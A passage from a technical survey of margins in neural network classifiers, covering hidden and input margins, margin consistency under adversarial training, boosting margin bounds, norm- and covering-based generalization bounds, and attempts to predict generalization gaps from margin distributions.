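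Chuang and colleagues trained two networks of the same type on CIFAR-10, one with the true labels and one with random labels. Both reached 100% training accuracy, but their test errors were 12.9% and 89.7%. The unnormalized output margins and linearized hidden margins hardly distinguished the two networks, but the same margins normalized by k-variance, which measures the spread within each class, did distinguish them. The activations of each class were less concentrated in the network trained on random labels.

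The advantage over total variance is less clear. Chuang and colleagues report that their measures beat the alternatives in six of the eight groups of networks from the public competition, but this counts the best of four versions in each group. Comparing linearized margins at the same layer, k-variance beats total variance in two groups at the first layer and in four at a deep layer. Mouton also judges the improvement slight and not universal.

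### What a hidden margin guarantees at the input

None of these normalizations turns a hidden margin into a distance between images. For that, one needs to know how far the feature map can stretch a change in the input. Let L_φ be the Lipschitz constant of the layers below the cut. The link takes three steps:

1. Let x\* be the boundary point nearest to x, so that the distance from x to x\* is the input margin.
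2. The two highest logits are equal at x\*, so φ(x\*) lies on the decision boundary in the hidden layer. The hidden margin is therefore at most the distance from φ(x) to φ(x\*).
3. The feature map stretches no distance by more than L_φ, so the distance from φ(x) to φ(x\*) is at most L_φ times the input margin.

Dividing by L_φ gives

input margin ≥ hidden margin / L_φ.

With a hidden margin of 2 and a constant of 50, the guaranteed input margin is 0.04. A change of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, alters each value by less than a fifth of one step on the 256-level brightness scale. Like m(x)/L, the guaranteed margin is only a lower limit.

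Rescaling the layer by ten changes the calculation to 20/500, which is still 0.04. L_φ is therefore the right quantity to divide by for a robustness guarantee. Dividing by the total variance would not give one, because the total variance measures how widely the data spread in the hidden layer, not how far a small change to one image can move its activations.

A Lipschitz constant that holds only near x can give a better guarantee. *Margin and Consistency Supervision for Calibrated and Robust Vision Models* (2026) proves such a guarantee for the output margin, with a radius that depends on the ratio of the margin to a local Lipschitz constant. Whether the constant is local or global, the inequality above requires the true hidden margin. A linearized margin can overestimate the true one and so give a false guarantee, except at the last hidden layer, where the linearization is exact.

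### Why a small hidden margin can be misleading

The inequality does not hold in reverse, so an example can be close to the boundary in a hidden layer and far from it at the input. One reason is that layers can shrink distances. For example, if a single neuron computes h = max(x, 0) and the decision boundary is at h = 0.1, then the input x = −5 gives h = 0 and a hidden margin of 0.1. The input margin is 5.1, because x has to rise from −5 to 0.1 before the prediction changes.

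Another reason is that the nearest boundary point in the hidden layer may not correspond to any input. For example, a network could have one input and two hidden neurons, h₁ = max(x, 0) and h₂ = max(−x, 0), with the predicted class leading by 3h₁ − 4h₂ + 1. At x = 3 the activations are (3, 0) and the lead is 10. The hidden classifier's weight vector (3, −4) has length 5, so the hidden margin is 2, and the nearest boundary point is (1.8, 1.6). No input produces these activations, because x would have to be positive and negative at once. The nearest input on the boundary is x = −0.25, which is 3.25 away from x = 3.

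Most points in a wide layer are unreachable in this way. In the convolutional networks that Jiang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, an image has 3,072 values and the first hidden layer has at least 49,152 activations, so the images fill a surface of at most 3,072 dimensions in the activation space. A ReLU layer also never produces negative activations, but the nearest boundary point may have some. The hidden margin is the distance to the nearest boundary point, whether or not any change to the image can reach it.

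### Margin consistency

These discrepancies would matter less if they affected all examples in a network alike, because the hidden margin would then still show which examples are closer to the boundary at the input. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, call a network margin-consistent if ranking all examples by output margin gives the same order as ranking them by input margin. They measure the output margin from the predicted class, so it is never negative.

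A Lipschitz constant does not ensure that output margins and input margins rank examples consistently, because it only gives a lower bound on each input margin. If the constant is 50 and two examples have output margins of 2 and 1, their input margins must be at least 0.04 and 0.02. The actual input margins could be 0.05 and 0.3, in which case the example with the larger output margin has the smaller input margin.

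The exact margin at the last hidden layer is the smallest value of (f_i − f_j)/‖w_i − w_j‖ over the other classes j. If the weight vectors of all pairs of classes are equally far apart, the denominator is constant and this margin is proportional to the output margin. Ngnawé and colleagues found this condition close enough to true in practice that using the exact hidden margin instead of the output margin changed their correlations by at most 0.04.

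They tested networks trained with various forms of adversarial training, most from the public collection RobustBench. For the main experiments, they estimated the input margins of all 10,000 test images in the maximum norm, using the FAB attack of Croce and Hein. They then computed the Kendall rank correlation between output and input margins, which is the share of image pairs that both margins rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders.

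| Networks | Norm for input margins | Number | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, two exceptions | Maximum | 2 | 0.28 and 0.43 |
| CIFAR-10, all others | Maximum | 17 | 0.68 to 0.82 |
| CIFAR-100 | Maximum | 13 | 0.74 to 0.85 |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean | 10 | 0.66 to 0.80 |
| ImageNet (1,000 images) | Maximum | 5 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.74 means that the two margins rank 87% of pairs in the same order. At 0.28, they do so for 64% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

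Ngnawé and colleagues prove that a network is perfectly consistent if and only if, for every perturbation size, some threshold on the output margin separates the vulnerable images from the robust ones. For real networks the separation is imperfect. On CIFAR-10, they counted an image as vulnerable if changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 could push it across the boundary. In the 17 more consistent networks, a threshold that caught 95% of the vulnerable images also flagged between 13% and 33% of the robust ones. In the two less consistent networks, it flagged about 83% of the robust ones.

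The thresholds varied between networks from 1.2 to 11.0 for the same perturbation size, so an output margin of 5 counts as safe in one network but not in another. Margin consistency concerns the order of examples within a network, so even with a high correlation, output margins cannot be used to compare the robustness of two networks.

Both exceptions were trained with methods that aim to enlarge input margins. The network with a correlation of 0.28 uses the method from *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), and the one with 0.43 uses a method that Xu and colleagues published in 2023. Enlarging input margins directly does not always break their link with output margins, since a network from Ding and colleagues trained for the Euclidean norm reached 0.66, not far below the others. Low robustness does not explain the exceptions either, because the network from Xu and colleagues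 had a robust accuracy of 63.9%, one of the highest among the CIFAR-10 networks tested.

Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that consistency arises when the feature map multiplies distances by roughly the same factor for every example, at least in the direction of the boundary. This would remove both of the problems in the toy networks above. In support, they found that the distance between an image's activations and those of its nearest adversarial example correlated with both the input margin and the output margin. This fits the hypothesis but does not show that the factor is constant.

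In the two exceptions, the last hidden layer still held information that the output margin did not capture. Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small additional network to estimate the input margin from that layer's activations, using 5,000 training images with known margins. Its estimates correlated better with the input margin than the output margin did, at 0.57 instead of 0.28 in one network and 0.62 instead of 0.43 in the other.

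Very long training may weaken consistency. When training continues long after the training error reaches zero, the activations of each class in the last hidden layer tend to gather around a single point. If they all coincided, every example of a class would have the same output margin, however far its input was from the decision boundary. In practice the collapse is incomplete, and Ngnawé and colleagues argue that the remaining differences carry the information about distance. Their results don't show how consistent networks are after standard training, because they tested only networks built to be robust.

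### Later work on output margins as a substitute

The output margin remains popular because it needs only one forward pass. *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection* (2026) lists it as a common measure for deciding which examples to perturb in adversarial training. Using it to find the examples closest to the boundary relies on margin consistency.

Other work also uses the network's response to a perturbation. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) proves that, for any classifier, if a change to an image flips the prediction, the original output margin was at most √2 times the Euclidean length of the change in the logits. For a flip, the fall in the winning logit and the rise in a rival logit must add up to at least the margin, and their sum is at most √2 times the length of the change in the logits.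 With an output margin of 3, a perturbation that moves the logits by a length of 2 cannot flip the prediction, because 2√2 is about 2.8.

This condition requires no Lipschitz constant, because one can measure the change in the logits for each image and perturbation. But a large change does not necessarily change the predicted class. If all ten logits rise by 1, the change has a length of about 3.2, but the output margin stays the same.

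*Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026) defines a related margin for linear classifiers on top of learned features. This "attackability-adjusted margin" is based on a linearized condition for when an attack flips the prediction, and the paper estimates from a sample how often the margin falls below a given value. The statistical guarantee for that estimate assumes a classifier chosen in advance. If the same examples were also used to train or select the classifier, a valid guarantee requires either a separate sample or a stronger bound that covers all the classifiers considered.

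## What learning theory says about margins and generalization

A trained network's margins are measured on the same examples used to train it, so a guarantee about new examples must account for every classifier that training might have produced. Learning theory provides such guarantees as generalization bounds, which are upper limits on the test error. A typical margin bound adds the share of training examples with a margin below some threshold to a penalty for the classifier's complexity. The penalty shrinks as the threshold or the number of examples grows. Researchers call a bound vacuous if it exceeds 1, because no error rate can be higher than that.

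### Boosting and the margin distribution

Margin distributions first became prominent in research on boosting, which combines many simple classifiers into a weighted vote. AdaBoost, the best-known boosting algorithm, adds one base classifier per round and concentrates each new one on the examples that earlier ones got wrong. *Boosting the Margin* (Schapire, Freund and colleagues, 1998) reports that test error can keep falling as the vote grows, even though one would expect a larger vote to overfit. On a dataset of letters, AdaBoost with decision trees reached zero training error after five rounds, when its test error was 8.4%. After 1,000 rounds, the vote contained more than two million tree nodes and its test error had fallen to 3.1%.

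The training error was zero throughout, but the margins kept changing. In a vote whose weights add up to 1, the margin of an example is the total weight of the votes for the correct class minus the highest total for any other class. This is an output margin, and it ranges from −1 to 1. After five rounds, 7.7% of the training examples had a margin below 0.5, and after 100 rounds none did.

For two classes, Schapire and colleagues proved that the following holds with high probability for every threshold θ above zero:

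test error ≤ share of training examples with margin at most θ + Õ(√(d / (nθ²))).

Here n is the number of training examples, d is the VC dimension of the family of base classifiers, and Õ hides constants and logarithmic factors. The number of rounds does not appear. The proof replaces the full vote with a small committee:

1. Draw N base classifiers at random, each with a probability equal to its weight in the vote, and give them equal votes.
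2. On any one example, the chance that the committee's margin exceeds the full vote's margin by more than θ/2 is at most e^(−Nθ²/8). The same limit applies to falling short by that much.
3. If there are H base classifiers to choose from, there are at most H^N committees. For small N this number is low enough that training error is close to test error for all of them at once.

A committee of 200 keeps the chance in step 2 below 0.2% at θ = 0.5, but at θ = 0.1 this takes a committee of 5,000. A vote with large margins can therefore be approximated by a small committee, however many classifiers the full vote contains. Schapire and colleagues acknowledged that their bounds were too loose for numerical predictions and offered them as an explanation of the shape of the error curves.

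### A larger smallest margin, a higher test error

In *Prediction Games and Arcing Algorithms*, Breiman (1999) tested whether large margins explain AdaBoost's success by comparing it with arc-gv, an algorithm that pushes the smallest margin in the training set towards its largest possible value. With decision trees of 16 leaves, arc-gv produced higher margins than AdaBoost across the whole distribution, but its test error was higher in almost every case. Breiman concluded that the margin explanation was incomplete.

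In *How Boosting the Margin Can Also Boost Classifier Complexity*, Reyzin and Schapire (2006) repeated the experiment on five datasets, with 500 rounds and ten random splits of each. The table gives AdaBoost's result first and arc-gv's second.

| Dataset | Test error (%) | Smallest margin | Average tree depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 2.46 / 3.04 | 0.61 / 0.64 | 7.86 / 9.71 |
| Ionosphere | 3.46 / 7.69 | 0.77 / 0.97 | 7.23 / 8.89 |
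| Digits 1 and 7 | 0.96 / 1.76 | 0.88 / 0.95 | 7.41 / 7.47 |
| Digits 4 and 9 | 2.04 / 2.38 | 0.49 / 0.53 | 6.70 / 7.39 |
| Splice | 3.18 / 3.45 | 0.42 / 0.46 | 6.67 / 7.12 |

Reyzin and Schapire's explanation, shown in the last column, is that arc-gv's trees were deeper, even though Breiman had fixed the number of leaves to keep the trees equally complex. Allowing deeper trees enlarges the family of base classifiers, which raises d in the bound and can cancel the benefit of larger margins. Arc-gv's individual trees also overfitted slightly more, with gaps between training and test error 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points wider than AdaBoost's. The evidence is uneven, though, because for the digits 1 and 7 the depths were almost the same, yet arc-gv's test error was nearly twice AdaBoost's.

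To hold complexity fixed, Reyzin and Schapire switched to decision stumps, which are trees with a single test. Arc-gv's smallest margin was now larger than AdaBoost's on three of the five datasets, but its average margin was far lower on all five, for example 0.05 instead of 0.20 for the digits 4 and 9. AdaBoost had the lower test error on four. This is consistent with the bound, because a few tiny margins add little to the share of examples with margins below θ, whereas lowering most of the margins adds a lot. Margins are therefore a fair basis for comparing two classifiers only if the classifiers are similarly complex, and even then the whole distribution matters, not just the smallest margin. Reyzin and Schapire found no base classifier with which arc-gv raised the whole distribution at fixed complexity, so they could not run the most direct test of the theory.

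*On the Doubt about Margin Explanation of Boosting* (2010) proves a bound that uses the same quantities as Schapire and colleagues' bound and is tighter than Breiman's bound based on the smallest margin. *Tight Margin-Based Generalization Bounds for Voting Classifiers over Finite Hypothesis Sets* (2025) gives the first bound with an asymptotically tight trade-off between the margin, the number of examples and the size of the base family. No general bound of this form can be better, up to constants, but it may still be inaccurate for a particular dataset.

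### Output margins and layer norms

The weights in a vote add up to 1, but the weights of a deep network have no fixed scale. Rescaling them can raise every output margin without changing a prediction, so a valid bound cannot depend on the raw output margin alone, as *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) points out. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, divide the margin by a quantity R computed from the weight matrices A₁ to A_L of the L layers. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every threshold γ above zero:

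test error ≤ share of training examples with output margin at most γ + Õ(B·R / (γ√n) + √(ln(1/δ) / n)),

where B is the root-mean-square length of the inputs. R is the product of two factors:

R = ‖A₁‖ · ‖A₂‖ · … · ‖A_L‖ × (r₁^(2/3) + r₂^(2/3) + … + r_L^(2/3))^(3/2).

In a ReLU network, the first factor is the upper limit on the Lipschitz constant described earlier, the product of the layers' spectral norms (their largest stretching factors). The second factor corrects for the number and size of the weights. To obtain r_i, one subtracts a reference matrix chosen before training (often zero) from A_i, adds up the lengths of the neurons' resulting incoming weight vectors, and divides the sum by ‖A_i‖.

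The theorem assumes independent examples from one distribution and activation functions that map zero to zero. The product arises because the proof replaces each layer's weights with the nearest entry in a finite list, and every later layer can amplify the resulting error. Apart from logarithmic factors, the bound does not depend directly on the number of parameters. If two networks have the same training data, the bound gives a stronger guarantee for the one with larger output margins relative to R.

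Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels. The raw output margins had similar distributions in both cases, but after division by R, the margins were clearly smaller for random labels. The next section covers the empirical question of whether such normalized margins also rank ordinary networks correctly.

Another problem is that the bound can be very large. In a ten-layer network where every weight matrix rotates a vector of 1,000 activations, with ReLUs between layers, every spectral norm is 1 because rotations preserve length, so the product of the norms is also 1. But each neuron's weight vector also has length 1, so with reference matrices of zero, every r_i is 1,000 and R is 10^(3/2) × 1,000, or about 31,600. For 50,000 training inputs of length 1, the complexity term is then about 141/γ, even without the hidden factors. The network's outputs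 have length at most 1, so no output margin can exceed √2, and the bound is at least 100.

Depth loosens the bound further if the layers can stretch their inputs. If each of ten layers has a spectral norm of 2, the product of the norms is 1,024. The margins would grow by that factor only if every layer stretched the actual examples by the full factor of 2.

### Input margins and covering numbers

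Bounds based on the input margin avoid the weights altogether. Xu and Mannor (2010), in *Robustness and Generalization*, start from the idea that a classifier should do about as well on a new example as on a similar training example. Sokolić, Giryes and colleagues (2016), in *Robust Large Margin Deep Neural Networks*, apply their result to deep networks. Suppose that every training example has an input margin greater than γ. The argument then runs as follows:

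1. Cover the set of possible inputs with balls of radius γ/2. The smallest number of balls that suffices is the covering number.
2. Turn the balls into cells that do not overlap, and make a separate copy of each cell for each class. The total number of cells, K, is the covering number times the number of classes.
3. Two inputs in the same cell are at most γ apart. If one of them is a training example, the network gives both the same prediction. They also have the same true class, so the network is right about both or wrong about both.
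4. Training error and test error can therefore differ only to the extent that the share of training examples in each cell differs from the probability of that cell.

The last difference is a matter of sampling, and a standard inequality limits it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|test error − training error| ≤ √((2K ln 2 + 2 ln(1/δ)) / n).

The network's width and depth do not appear in the bound, and the only assumption about the data is that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. However, K can be very large. If the inputs fill a k-dimensional set, the covering number grows like (C/γ)^k, where C depends on the size and shape of the set. Doubling every margin therefore shrinks the bound on the gap by a factor of 2^(k/2).

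Suppose the data fill a ten-dimensional set ten margins wide in every direction. Dividing each direction into ten parts gives K = 10¹⁰ cells. With 50,000 training images, as in CIFAR-10, the bound on the difference between the two error rates is √(2 × 10¹⁰ × 0.69 / 50,000), or about 530, but that difference can never exceed 1. At most 50,000 of the cells, or one in 200,000, contain a training image, and the margins of the training images give no information about the network's behaviour in the others.

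The count of 10¹⁰ is too low, because opposite corners of a ten-dimensional cube one margin wide are more than three margins apart. The formula of Sokolić and colleagues, with C/γ = 10 and ten classes, gives about 53,000 instead of 530. Changing the other assumptions within reason doesn't rescue the bound:

- Doubling the margins reduces the simple count to 5¹⁰ cells and the bound from 530 to about 16.
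- Getting the bound down to 0.1 at the original margins would take about 1.4 trillion training images.
- With only four dimensions, there would be 10⁴ cells and the bound would be 0.53, which is below 1 but still weak.

Ten margins is also a narrow width for real images. Perturbations of length 0.25 changed nearly all predictions of the standard ResNet-50 described earlier, so ten margins is at most about 2.5 for most images, and photographs usually differ from one another by far more than that. Data that lie near a low-dimensional set need fewer cells, but the number still grows exponentially with that set's dimension. *Robustness Implies Generalization via Data-Dependent Generalization Bounds* (2022) derives versions of the bound that depend on the training sample as well as on K.

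### Perturbing every layer at once

Wei and Ma (2021), in *Improved Sample Complexities for Deep Networks and Robust Classification*, change the margin instead of the quantity that divides it. Their all-layer margin is the smallest combined perturbation, applied to all layers at once, that makes the network misclassify the example. If layer i computes the function f_i, its perturbed activations are

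h_i = f_i(h_{i−1}) + δ_i‖h_{i−1}‖, with h₀ = x,

and the all-layer margin m(x) is the smallest value of √(‖δ₁‖² + … + ‖δ_L‖²) that changes the correct prediction to a wrong one. Multiplying each perturbation by the length of the previous layer's activations puts the layers on a comparable scale.

A network with one input and two layers shows how the all-layer margin differs from a hidden margin. Let f₁(h) = h and f₂(h) = h − 0.5, and let the network predict the correct class when the final value is positive. At x = 1 the final value is 0.5. Perturbing only one layer requires a perturbation of size 0.5 to bring this value to zero. If both layers change, each δ can be about −0.29, since 0.71 × 0.71 is about 0.5, and the combined size is only 0.41. The all-layer margin cannot exceed the hidden margin at any single layer divided by the length of the previous layer's activations, because its definition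 allows perturbing just one layer.

For networks with zero training error, Wei and Ma prove that with high probability

test error ≲ (C₁ + … + C_L)/√n × √(average of 1/m(x)² over the training set) × log² n + a small term.

The symbol ≲ means "at most, up to a constant factor". Each C_i measures the complexity of the functions layer i can compute, and for neural networks it grows with the norms of that layer's weights. The bound adds the layers' complexities instead of multiplying them, so depth alone no longer makes it grow exponentially.

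The average of 1/m² gives small margins great weight. If 99% of the examples have an all-layer margin of 1 and the rest have 0.01, the square root of the average is about 10, compared with 1 if all margins were 1. In the bounds of Schapire and Bartlett, by contrast, examples below the threshold affect the bound only through their share of the data, not through how small their margins are.

Wei and Ma also show that the all-layer margin is large when the output margin is large and the activations and the slopes between layers are moderate, so the bound can be restated in terms of these quantities, which are easier to compute. Replacing them with their worst values near each training example gives a similar bound on the error under adversarial perturbations. Training can enlarge the all-layer margin directly, as a later section describes.

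The bound can still be large. At n = 50,000, log² n divided by √n is about 0.52 with natural logarithms. Even if the hidden constant is only 1, the sum of the complexities times the square root of the average must be below about 1.9 for the bound to be non-vacuous.

### The objection to uniform convergence

The bound of Bartlett and colleagues relies on uniform convergence, which limits the difference between training and test error for all classifiers in a family at once. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, argue that such bounds have a more basic problem than their size. They trained five-layer networks on handwritten digits until 99% of the examples had an output margin of at least 10. As the number of training examples n grew, the test error fell in proportion to n^(−0.43). But the complexity terms in the bound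 by Bartlett and colleagues and in a similar bound by Neyshabur and colleagues grew at least as fast as n^0.68. Ten times as much data reduced the test error by a factor of 2.7 but made the bounds almost five times larger. The main cause was the product of the spectral norms, which grew roughly in proportion to n. In these experiments, they updated the weights after every example, and the bounds scaled better with n when they used larger batches.

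Nagarajan and Kolter then constructed a linear classifier for which every two-sided uniform convergence bound must fail, that is, every bound that limits the difference between training and test error in both directions. Each input consists of a short signal, which determines the class, and D coordinates of random noise, where D is much larger than n. The weights start at zero, and training adds each example to them once, with a sign that depends on its class. The output, counted as positive when it favours the true class, then takes the following values:

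- For a new example, the signal contributes 4. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of 32√(n/D), or about 1 if D is 1,000 times n. The classifier is almost always right.
- For a training example, the signal again contributes 4, but the noise now matches a part of the weights that came from the same example. This adds about 32, for a total of 36.
- For a training example with its noise reversed in sign, the total is about 4 − 32 = −28, and the classifier is wrong.

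Reversing the noise in the whole training set therefore produces a dataset on which the classifier gets everything wrong. Since positive and negative noise are equally likely, this dataset is just as probable as the original training set. The classifier's error on it is 1, while its test error is close to zero. A uniform bound has to cover this gap, so it must be close to 1. The bound may fail on a small fraction of all possible datasets, but these must be the same datasets for every classifier, and each classifier has a bad dataset of its own. The bound stays close to 1 even if the family is restricted to classifiers that training produces and all of them have a tiny test error.

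They found the same effect in a trained ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units. The two classes were points on spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions, and the test error fell steadily as the training set grew. But when they moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and relabeled it to match, the network misclassified every moved point. Around each training point, the network had extended that point's class across the gap of 0.1 between the spheres. The boundary in this direction was farther from the training points than a correct boundary between the spheres could be, so the large margin did not reflect the true classes.

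Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that the theorem covers only two-sided bounds and does not rule out that uniform convergence works for networks trained with explicit regularization such as weight decay. They argue, however, that bounds from the widely used PAC-Bayes framework, which usually limit only how far test error can exceed training error, also become nearly vacuous in their examples. Xu and Mannor's argument from cells takes a different approach, since it compares a learned classifier only with the training set on which it has large margins.

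Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that uniform convergence can still bound part of the generalization gap. They compare the learned classifier with a surrogate, a similar classifier from a simpler family, and split the gap into three parts: the difference between the two classifiers' test errors, the surrogate's own generalization gap, and the difference between their training errors. Only the surrogate's gap requires uniform convergence. In an example modelled on Nagarajan and Kolter's, they obtain the surrogate by retraining on data that are partly redrawn at random. In linear regression with more features than examples, they use the solution that training would find if the labels contained no noise. The method yields meaningful bounds in both cases, but it requires a suitable surrogate and other ways to control the remaining two parts. Negrea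 and colleagues do not provide a surrogate for a practical deep network.

A later paper, *Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (2022), studies bounds that divide some complexity term by a power of the margin, for linear problems with many more dimensions than examples. With a probability of nearly one half over the training set, any such bound stays above a fixed constant, even for the classifier with the largest possible margin. A weak margin bound therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the classifier has small margins.

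### Which bounds are non-vacuous

Norm-based bounds have remained weak for deep networks with their weights as trained. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes them as vacuous for networks with more parameters than examples. Nong and Ledent (2026), in *Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity*, also call them vacuous for networks whose norms are unconstrained, and attribute this mainly to the product of the layer norms.

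The exception they discuss is a PAC-Bayes bound for two-layer networks, based on the norms of the weights. It is non-vacuous, but it applies to a network whose weights are drawn at random around the trained ones. Versions for a single fixed network again include a factor that grows with width. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) also studies two-layer ReLU networks. Its experiments use networks with up to 262,144 hidden units on two-class problems, separating the digit 1 from 7 and CIFAR-10's airplanes from automobiles.

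Nong and Ledent's own bounds keep the output margin and use the fact that many trained weights are close to zero. If most weights are exactly zero, the gap is at most of order √(L × number of non-zero weights / n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For ten layers and 50,000 examples, this is below 1 only with fewer than 5,000 non-zero weights, and modern image classifiers have millions. *Spectrum-Adaptive Generalization Bounds for Trained Deep Transformers* (2026) uses the singular values of the trained weight matrices to extend norm-based bounds to Transformers, the architecture behind most language models.

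Non-vacuous bounds for larger networks have mostly come from other methods, which compress the network, round its weights or randomize them. The guarantee often holds only for the modified network. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) aims to give guarantees for the original network. But *Bound to Disagree* (2026) classifies Than and Phan's 2025 guarantees for trained models as vacuous. Those guarantees, like Xu and Mannor's, depend on dividing the input space into cells.

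## Predicting the generalization gap from margin distributions

A bound far above 1 could still be useful if it were higher for networks that generalize worse. The same is true of any complexity measure, a number computed from a trained network and its training data to rank networks by how well they generalize. With a reliable measure, one could choose between networks without holding back data for a test set. It might also help explain why some networks generalize better than others.

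In 2018 Jiang and colleagues tried to predict the size of the generalization gap from the combined margins of several layers. Their predictions were close in three large collections of networks, but tests on other collections have given more mixed results.

### Twenty numbers per network

The method reduces each trained network to 20 numbers and fits a linear formula to them:

1. For every correctly classified training example, compute the linearized margin between the true class and the highest-scoring other class. Do this at the input and at three evenly spaced hidden layers.
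2. Divide the margins at each layer by the spread of that layer's activations, as described earlier, so that rescaling the layer has no effect.
3. Describe the margins at each layer with five numbers: the lower quartile Q₁, the median Q₂, the upper quartile Q₃, a lower fence and an upper fence.
4. Take the logarithms of these 20 numbers, θ₁ to θ₂₀.
5. Using networks whose generalization gap is known, find the coefficients that make the following formula fit best:

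predicted gap = b + a₁ ln θ₁ + a₂ ln θ₂ + … + a₂₀ ln θ₂₀.

The fences come from box plots, where a value is an outlier if it lies more than 1.5 times Q₃ − Q₁ beyond the nearer quartile. If Q₁ is 0.2 and Q₃ is 0.5, margins above 0.5 + 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.95 are outliers, and the upper fence is the largest margin that is not an outlier. A few extreme examples therefore have little influence. Always choosing four layers keeps the number of statistics the same for networks of different depths.

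The logarithms make the predicted gap depend on relative changes in each statistic. With a coefficient of −0.1, doubling a statistic lowers the predicted gap by 0.1 × ln 2, or about 7 percentage points, whether the statistic goes from 0.1 to 0.2 or from 1 to 2. Without logarithms, the second change would affect the prediction ten times as much as the first.

### Three collections of networks

Jiang and colleagues trained 216 nine-layer convolutional networks and 216 ResNets on CIFAR-10, and 324 ResNets on CIFAR-100, a similar set of images with 100 classes. The ResNets were 32-layer convolutional networks with shortcut connections that carry activations past some of the layers.

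To obtain different generalization gaps, they varied the networks' width, the strength of weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and data augmentation, which adds shifted, cropped and mirrored copies of the training images. For the convolutional networks, they also varied dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and trained some of the networks on data with 20% wrong labels.

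The table shows the fit of the full method, then of reduced versions and two baselines. The figures are adjusted R² except in the first three rows.

| | Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-10 | ResNet, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 216 | 216 | 324 |
| Generalization gap (percentage points) | 1 to 35 | 6 to 13.5 | 1 to 75 |
| Full method, R² on held-out networks | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
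| Full method | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.97 |
| Without logarithms | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Five moments instead of quartiles and fences | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Best four of the 20 statistics | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.93 |
| Best single layer | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.95 |
| Best single statistic, at all four layers | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Output margins with spectral normalization | 0.73 | – | – |
| Input margins from the Jacobian | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.47 |

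Adjusted R² is lowered to account for the number of statistics in the formula. With 216 networks and 20 statistics, the adjustment multiplies the unexplained share by 215/195, so an R² of 0.946 becomes 0.94. For the held-out figures, Jiang and colleagues fitted the formula to 90% of the networks, predicted the gaps of the remaining 10%, and repeated this for ten splits. These figures are only slightly lower, so the formula also works on networks it was not fitted to. But each combination of settings occurs two or three times in the collections. Unless the splits kept such networks together, many held-out networks closely resembled one used for fitting.

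The reduced versions show that one layer is often not enough. For the ResNets on CIFAR-10, the best single layer explains less than half of the variation, while all four together explain 87%. The best layer is the last of the three hidden layers for both CIFAR-10 collections, but the first for CIFAR-100, where the first explains 95% of the variation and the last only 54%.

The spectral baseline divides the output margins by Bartlett and colleagues' measure of the weight matrices and summarizes them with the same five statistics. The best four of the 20 statistics reach 0.89, so the baseline's lower score is not simply due to using fewer statistics, although picking the best four after the fact gives them an advantage. Jiang and colleagues left this baseline out for ResNets because it was unclear how to apply the bound to shortcut connections.

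The other baseline uses a margin that Sokolić and colleagues compute from the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of all the logits with respect to the input. On held-out networks, this baseline's R² was negative in all three collections, which means its predictions were worse than predicting the average gap for every network.

### What the fit does and does not establish

The margin distributions show a clearer pattern at the hidden layers than at the input. Of the three example networks described at the start, the one with 85.1% test accuracy has larger hidden margins than the one with 55.2%, but slightly smaller input margins. The less accurate network also had corrupted labels, so this pair does not separate the effect of generalization from that of label noise.

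A good fit does not show that larger margins go with smaller gaps. In the regression for CIFAR-100, the coefficients at the first hidden layer include −14.3 for Q₃, 9.95 for the upper fence and 4.66 for Q₁. If every margin at this layer doubled, these contributions would mostly cancel, leaving a small increase in the predicted gap. The formula evidently depends on the shapes of the distributions and on differences between layers, not only on the size of the margins. Coefficients of opposite sign are common when a regression's inputs rise and fall together, as quartiles of the same distribution do.

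Jiang and colleagues fitted one formula to several collections of networks at once to test whether the coefficients suit only the family of networks that produced them. The adjusted R² was 0.91 for both types of network on CIFAR-10, 0.96 for ResNets on both datasets, and 0.93 for all the networks together. One set of coefficients can therefore work for different architectures and datasets. But the networks used to fit the formula came from the same collections as the networks whose gaps it was meant to predict. Fitting the formula to one collection and predicting another would have been a harder test.

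The collections also contain easy cases. Some of the small gaps come from weight decay so strong that it lowered training accuracy, and some of the large ones may come from wrong labels, which margins detect well. It is harder to predict which of two networks will do better when both fit correctly labelled data almost perfectly.

### The 2020 competition

The Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning (PGDL) competition posed this harder problem in 2020. Each team submitted a program that took a trained network and its training data and returned a single number, which was supposed to be larger for networks with a larger generalization gap (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organizers ran the programs on their own server, so teams could not fit coefficients to the networks used to decide the result.

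The 550 networks are divided into eight tasks, numbered 1 to 9 with no Task 3. Each task has one dataset and one type of convolutional architecture. Teams could download the networks of Tasks 1 and 2 and see their scores on Tasks 4 and 5 during the competition. Only Tasks 6 to 9 counted for the final ranking.

Within a task, the networks differ in their hyperparameters, which are set before training. These include depth, width, weight decay, dropout and batch size (the number of examples per weight update). According to Mouton, all the networks reached a training accuracy of at least 99%. Ranking them by generalization gap is therefore practically the same as ranking them by test accuracy in reverse.

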